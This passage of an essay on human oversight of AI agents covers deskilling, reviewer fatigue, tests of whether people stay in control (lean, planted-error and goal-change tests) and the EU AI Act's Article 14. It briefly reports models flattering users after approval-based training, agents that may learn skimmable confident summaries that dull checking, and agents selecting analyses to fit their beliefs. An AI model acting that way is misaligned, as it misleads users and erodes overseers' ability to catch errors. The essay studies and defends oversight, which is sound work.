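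*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those who had made the rosters of two elite contests. This is probably because some people use AI to add to their practice while others use it to replace practice.

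*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%, while confidence in checking AI's answers declined. The paper interprets this decline as a loss of skill, but people may instead have learned how hard those answers are to check. None of these longer studies tested experienced professionals' unaided judgment before and after months of working with a language model.

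### The case that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the danger is clear enough to act on now. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising current agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while following an agent's plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than users can review them. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan describes. The more they rely on shortcuts, the less they practise the careful checking they will need when something goes wrong.

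Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a company treats a tired user's approvals as signs of success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then check even less. They report no experiment testing this prediction, but it is plausible because training on users' approval has already contributed to models flattering users.

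Mitchell and colleagues also treat fatigue and loss of skill together, though the two need different remedies. Rest helps a tired reviewer recover but can't teach someone a method they never learned. The evidence for fatigue is much stronger. For lasting effects, they rely partly on the brain recordings from the essay study, which are weak evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in moments that make people think. An agent could have users record their own view before seeing its recommendation, ask what evidence would change their minds, or group related changes into one review. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers, schedule regular work without AI, and plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Employers should also stop rewarding sheer output and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The authors acknowledge that monitoring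 reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of good oversight may stop working once people have a reason to game it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for them to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. They argue more convincingly that better explanations won't solve the problem, because an explanation helps only a reader who has the knowledge and attention to judge it, and can itself be wrong.

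### Which skills can safely lapse

Not every skill is worth keeping. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* observes that a person and an AI together are often more capable, even if the person becomes less capable alone, and that research on earlier technologies mostly weighs against fears of deskilling. Shen and Tamkin also expect remembering function syntax to matter less. If a separate program can recompute every total in the brief, the council loses little when the analyst forgets how to write the code.

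However, an automatic check covers only what someone thought to check. It can confirm that a regression used every row in the file but miss that the file leaves out the people who struggled on the course. Bainbridge raised a related problem when she asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. Using a second model to check the first may not help, because both could miss the same problems. No check can determine what the brief should measure, either.

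Some skills also help people recognise problems they weren't looking for. In Anthropic's interviews, a security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. The analyst can therefore let a skill lapse if another check would catch the resulting errors and someone else can tell when that check has failed. Syntax and chart formatting probably meet these conditions, but knowing why a comparison group might be misleading doesn't, because the analyst needs that knowledge to ask for the right check.

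### What a team can do

Regular work without AI follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. An analyst could plan and run one small evaluation alone each month, then compare it with the model's version. Oertel and colleagues' results suggest the analyst would understand that evaluation better, but none of the studies above tests whether occasional unaided work preserves a skill. A team also can't assume people will comply. In an early pilot for the Trio study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

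Asking for explanations has better support, especially when people also attempt the work themselves. The mathematics experiment shows that hints can avoid the harm that ready-made solutions cause, at least for students. Making help convenient may still weaken people's skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people used AI more when requests cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. A team could therefore set its assistant to give a hint first and the full solution only on a second request. Offering only reflective questions would probably go too far. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students given direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect.

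Rotating reviewers should help with fatigue, and also with lost practice if people rotate into tasks they do without AI. But a new reviewer may catch less than the person who worked on the draft, a drawback that Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found fewer errors in unfamiliar code than in code they had made with the model, and took about twice as long to find each one. A new reviewer may still question an assumption that everyone else has stopped noticing. For the job-training brief, the new reviewer could go through the analysis plan with the analyst before reading the draft.

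Planting errors would show whether reviewers still catch them. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. An undiscovered error could also reach the council. It is safer to plant errors in a copy of an old brief and tell reviewers it is an exercise, though they will probably read it more carefully than usual. The errors should include a poorly chosen comparison group as well as a wrong total, since the team can leave the total to a program.

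New staff need more of this practice than experienced colleagues, who learned to run an evaluation before they had a model to do it for them. A new analyst could do the first few evaluations mostly by hand, using the model to explain methods and criticise the plan. They could then let the model do the routine coding once they can reliably find its errors.

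## Testing whether the person is in control

Practice at finding errors helps only if people still find them in ordinary work, with a deadline coming and a confidently worded draft to check. To learn whether they do, a team has to test its people and its system together. It should test one or two decisions that matter, because a single score for the whole system would not show which decisions people no longer control. For the job-training brief, the decision to test is whether to measure employment or earnings.

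### Why the usual measures mislead

Many products log how often people approve the model's suggestions, but that rate depends on how good the suggestions are as well as how carefully people check them. If nearly every suggestion is sound, a careful reviewer will approve about as many as someone who approves them all without reading. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers avoided this problem by inserting a command that nobody should have approved. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development with AI agents, notes that an approval record also can't show whether the person evaluated the alternatives independently.

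The share of the text that a person wrote doesn't show how much of the content they decided. An analyst could rewrite nine sentences in ten and keep the model's conclusion, or change the conclusion with a one-line instruction and write nothing else. Using copyright to test for control has the same limit, because copyright protects a text's wording rather than its conclusions.

People can also be satisfied with help that works against them. In the emotional scenarios of the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 86.5% of people called one of the secretly biased advisors helpful, and 87.2% called the neutral one helpful, according to Nonalgorithmic. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold goods for people, and Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The weaker model got worse prices. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports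 that the weaker model's users rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for the stronger model's users. Of 28 people who had used both models, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

Asking people whether the work feels like their own seems more direct. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) tested how well that feeling matches what people say in public. In 2022 they asked 30 people to post four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 postcard, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last as it was. They then moved a slider between "me" and "AI" to answer questions such as "To whom should this text belong?"

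Participants mostly said that the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI, yet only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author on any given kind of postcard. Even for the postcard they couldn't change, 23 didn't mention it. In a second study, 96 people received finished postcards and picked the authors from a list. Of these, 71 credited the AI, probably in part because seeing the list reminded them that they could. When the researchers said that a person called Sasha had written the text, 79 credited a human ghostwriter. People's sense of owning a postcard was only weakly correlated with whether they credited the AI (0.24), so measuring one is not a good substitute for measuring the other.

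Participants in the first study also reported who was in control of the content. They felt more in control when they could edit a postcard than when they could only choose one, but their sense of control was no different whether they chose from three or were given one. Their sense of ownership did not differ significantly between the three AI conditions. A team that asked only about ownership could therefore miss a difference in how much control people feel.

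These were low-stakes texts from an old model, and the differences between the conditions were obvious to everyone. Feelings are less informative when the influence is hard to notice. In the judgment-call trial, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although coin flips had settled most of their analysis. Ratings of ownership and agency are useful for learning how people experience a system, but they can't establish who made the decisions.

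### The lean test

A lean test measures how much the model's preference changes what people choose. It has four steps:

1. The team picks a decision with two defensible options, and asks someone outside the test to confirm that both are defensible.
2. For each session, software picks at random which option the model will favour.
3. The model makes an honest case for that option. It can't invent facts, and it gives way if the data clearly contradict it.
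4. Someone who doesn't know the model's lean records which option the finished work uses.

Suppose 40 analysts each write one brief. Option A is employment after six months and option B is earnings after two years. When the model leans to A, 17 of 20 analysts choose A. When it leans to B, 4 of 20 choose A. The flip rate is

P(A, when the model leans to A) − P(A, when the model leans to B) = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

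or 65 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.12

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 23.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 42 to 89. A method better suited to small samples gives about 35 to 80. The effect is large either way, but 40 sessions are too few to measure it precisely. If the 40 sessions came from ten people doing four each, the interval should be wider, because choices by the same person tend to be similar.

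Agreement is the share of sessions in which the analyst chose what the model favoured. Here it is 33 of 40 sessions (17 + 16), or 82.5%. When the model's lean is assigned at random, with half the sessions leaning each way, agreement would be about 50% if the lean had no effect. Without random assignment, high agreement is much weaker evidence of influence. If the model always favoured employment and 85% of analysts would have chosen employment anyway, agreement would be 85% even though the model had no influence.

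If nobody does the opposite of what the model suggests, the figures also imply that about 65% of analysts would follow it either way, 20% would choose employment regardless and 15% would choose earnings regardless. The test can't show which group an analyst belongs to, because each made only one decision. Testing one person would take many decisions, with the model's lean chosen at random for each.

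The judgment-call trial used deliberately strong leans, so a product team should also run a version where the model mentions its preference only as it normally would. The team can also have the model build one of the two options into the first draft without comment, which is how the employment measure got into the brief.

A high flip rate doesn't show whether people were persuaded or just went along, or whether following the model was a mistake. People may not be in control even when the rate is low, because the model could have determined a choice the team didn't think to test, such as which people to leave out of the data.

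### The planted-error test

A planted-error test measures whether people notice and correct a plain error. The team copies an old brief and inserts one error that the analyst would want to fix, such as a comparison group that includes people who later took the course. The analyst then works on the draft as usual, and the team records whether the error remains at the end.

If 3 of 20 analysts correct it, the catch rate is 15%. The simple formula for an interval would run below zero here, so it is better to use Wilson's:

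[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. So the team can conclude that most people miss this error, but can't tell whether one in 20 or one in three would catch it.

The test also needs drafts without a planted error. If analysts also objected to the comparison group in 3 of 20 sound briefs, a catch rate of 15% would not show that they could tell a good comparison from a bad one. A short interview afterwards can distinguish people who never noticed the error from those who noticed it but thought it too small to fix.

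The best errors to plant are ones the model has made before, because invented errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The error should also be in the draft when the person first sees it. Otherwise they could find it by remembering an earlier version, as many people did in Oertel and colleagues' experiment.

Errors can be planted only where there is a right answer, so this test doesn't cover judgment calls. A person could catch every planted error and still let the model make those calls.

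### The goal-change test

In a goal-change test, the team gives people different goals and checks whether the finished work changes to match. For example, half the analysts read that a council set up a job scheme to get people into work quickly, and the other half read that it set up the scheme to get people out of low-paid work. The data and the rest of the task are the same. The goal should appear in the analyst's background reading, not in the agent's files, and it shouldn't name a measure, because the team is testing whether the analyst turns the goal into a decision.

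A team can run this together with the lean test by randomising the goal and the lean separately. The 40 sessions above might divide like this:

| Analyst's goal | Chose employment when the model leaned to employment | Chose employment when the model leaned to earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Get people into work quickly | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Get people out of low-paid work | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

*Invented results. The columns add up to 17 of 20 and 4 of 20.*

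Thirteen of the 20 analysts whose goal was quick employment measured employment, compared with 8 of the 20 whose goal was better pay. The goal shifted the share who measured employment by 25 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to 55, while the model's lean shifted it by 65. The most worrying result is that seven of the ten analysts who were told that the council cared about low pay still measured employment after the model argued for it.

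When a team measures the flip rate and the effect of the person's goal on the same decision, in equal groups, the two can't add up to more than 100 points. If the flip rate is 65, the goal's effect can be at most 35, so the two numbers are easier to interpret together than alone.

A change in the product can be a bad sign. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, and after exploring many analyses they tended to select final ones that fitted their beliefs. An agent given a goal could similarly find whatever result the analyst seems to want. Before the test, the team should therefore write down what should change with the goal and what must stay fixed. For example, the choice of headline measure should depend on the goal, but the estimated effect on employment should stay the same if the people and method do.

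An analyst can also pass the test by pasting the background reading into the chat and letting the agent work out what it implies. This is still a useful form of control, since clearer instructions seemed to reduce one model's own slant in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*. But it doesn't show that the analyst would notice if the agent got the goal wrong. The team can estimate how much the analyst adds by running the agent alone with each goal in its instructions and comparing the results.

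The test leaves out the person's own goal. The team gives participants a written goal to work towards, but in ordinary work nobody may have stated one. Someone who follows a written goal well might still fail to ask the council what it wants.

### Running the tests fairly

All three tests withhold details that would change how participants behave, but the team can still ask for real consent. It can tell participants that the study is about how people work with the assistant, that the assistant's behaviour will vary, that some material may contain deliberate mistakes, and that the team will explain everything at the end. Mentioning mistakes will make some people read more carefully, so the catch rate may be higher than in ordinary work. That seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving colleagues. Participants should be free to refuse, to stop, and to withdraw their data once they know what the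 test was.

Employees may find it hard to refuse their manager, so someone else should recruit them and keep the individual results. The team should publish only group figures and keep the results out of performance reviews. Otherwise people will learn to object to everything, which raises the number of errors they catch without improving their judgment.

One person should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm afterwards that none has reached a live document. It also makes sense to run the lean and goal tests first, because people who have just learned about a planted error will be suspicious of everything the model produces next.

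In the debriefing, the team should tell each participant which option the model was set to favour, give the best case for the other one, and point out any planted error. Co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that this may not undo the influence, so a lean test should use a question that nobody will need a view on later, such as which method an invented council should use, rather than one about politics or a participant's own life.

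Finally, before it collects any data, the team should write down its main measure, its sample size and what result would make it change the system. With only 20 people in each group, it can easily find a striking number by chance if it checks enough measures.

### Reading the results together

In the invented results above, the lean moved the outcome measure by 65 points, the goal moved it by perhaps 25, and 15% of people caught a serious error. These analysts had little more than formal control over the verdict. Most real results will be less clear, and two kinds of user are easy to misjudge.

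One is the person who follows good advice. Someone who accepts nearly everything from a reliable model may be using it well. The other overrides the model often, which looks like independence, but is usually wrong to do so. The difference appears when the steps have right answers. Suppose each of them reviews 100 steps, of which the model got 90 right:

| | Follows good advice | Overrides often |
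|---|---|---|
| Suggestions approved | 94 | 70 |
| Model's 10 errors corrected | 5 | 5 |
| Model's 90 correct steps made wrong | 1 | 25 |
| Steps right in the end | 94 | 70 |

Both people caught half of the model's errors, so they would score the same on a planted-error test that included no sound drafts. The second person looks more in control by approval rate. But approving everything would have produced 90 correct steps, so the first person improved the work and the second made it worse. The second person's judgment affects the result, which is part of effective control, but they lack the ability to tell which suggestions go against their own aims. They probably need training on those steps, or a rule that leaves the steps to the model with spot checks.

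*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a similar comparison for decisions that are harder to grade. Clinicians got AI advice on three of their first four cases. The case without advice was chosen at random and showed how they decided without help. The researchers then compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with an estimate of what always following the AI would have produced. A team can use both baselines, people alone and the model alone. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, their review adds nothing to accuracy, though it may still matter for other reasons.

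On judgment calls there is no score to compare, so the team must look at where people follow the model. A person who follows good advice sensibly will have a high flip rate on choices that their goal doesn't settle, such as which of two sound statistical methods to use. On the choice between employment and earnings, their flip rate should be low and their goal should have a large effect. If the flip rate is equally high on both, people are probably not distinguishing advice on methods from advice on what the council should want. *Everything but the Software* proposes having the person record the alternatives and their reasons before accepting an agent's recommendation. The study didn't test this procedure, but the notes would help a team interpret a high flip rate.

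### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for human oversight of "high-risk" AI. According to the National Law Review, one group of these systems, listed in Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Another group is AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Most writing and coding assistants fall outside both groups. The job-training brief probably does too, although a system that decided who got a place on the course might not.

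Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. Its provider must supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act doesn't prescribe any of the tests in the second column, but they show what evidence a team could gather for each:

| What overseers must be able to do | A way to test it |
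|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Planted errors |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | A lean test, then a question about how much the model influenced them |
| Interpret its output correctly | Planted errors in how a draft explains its results |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A goal change that makes the model's suggestion unsuitable |
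| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | A timed drill |

The Act addresses the second problem, automation bias, which it defines as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. However, it requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings helped little in the co-writing experiments.

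It is also unclear whether the definition covers judgment calls. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that research on over-reliance usually assumes there is a right answer, so over-relying means accepting a wrong recommendation. An analyst who chooses whichever of two defensible measures the model favors hasn't over-relied in that sense, though "automatically relying" might be broad enough to include this. Article 14 is meant to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to ensure that people's work follows their own goals. A system could plausibly comply and still have a flip rate of 65 points on a decision like the analyst's.

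Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm any identification made by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum uses. If two reviewers each caught 15% of errors independently, together they would catch about 28%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because they are likely to miss many of the same errors.

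None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

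The regulation gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems that meet the official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard has appeared so far. It covers how providers manage quality, so there is still no official standard for showing that an overseer can do what Article 14 requires.
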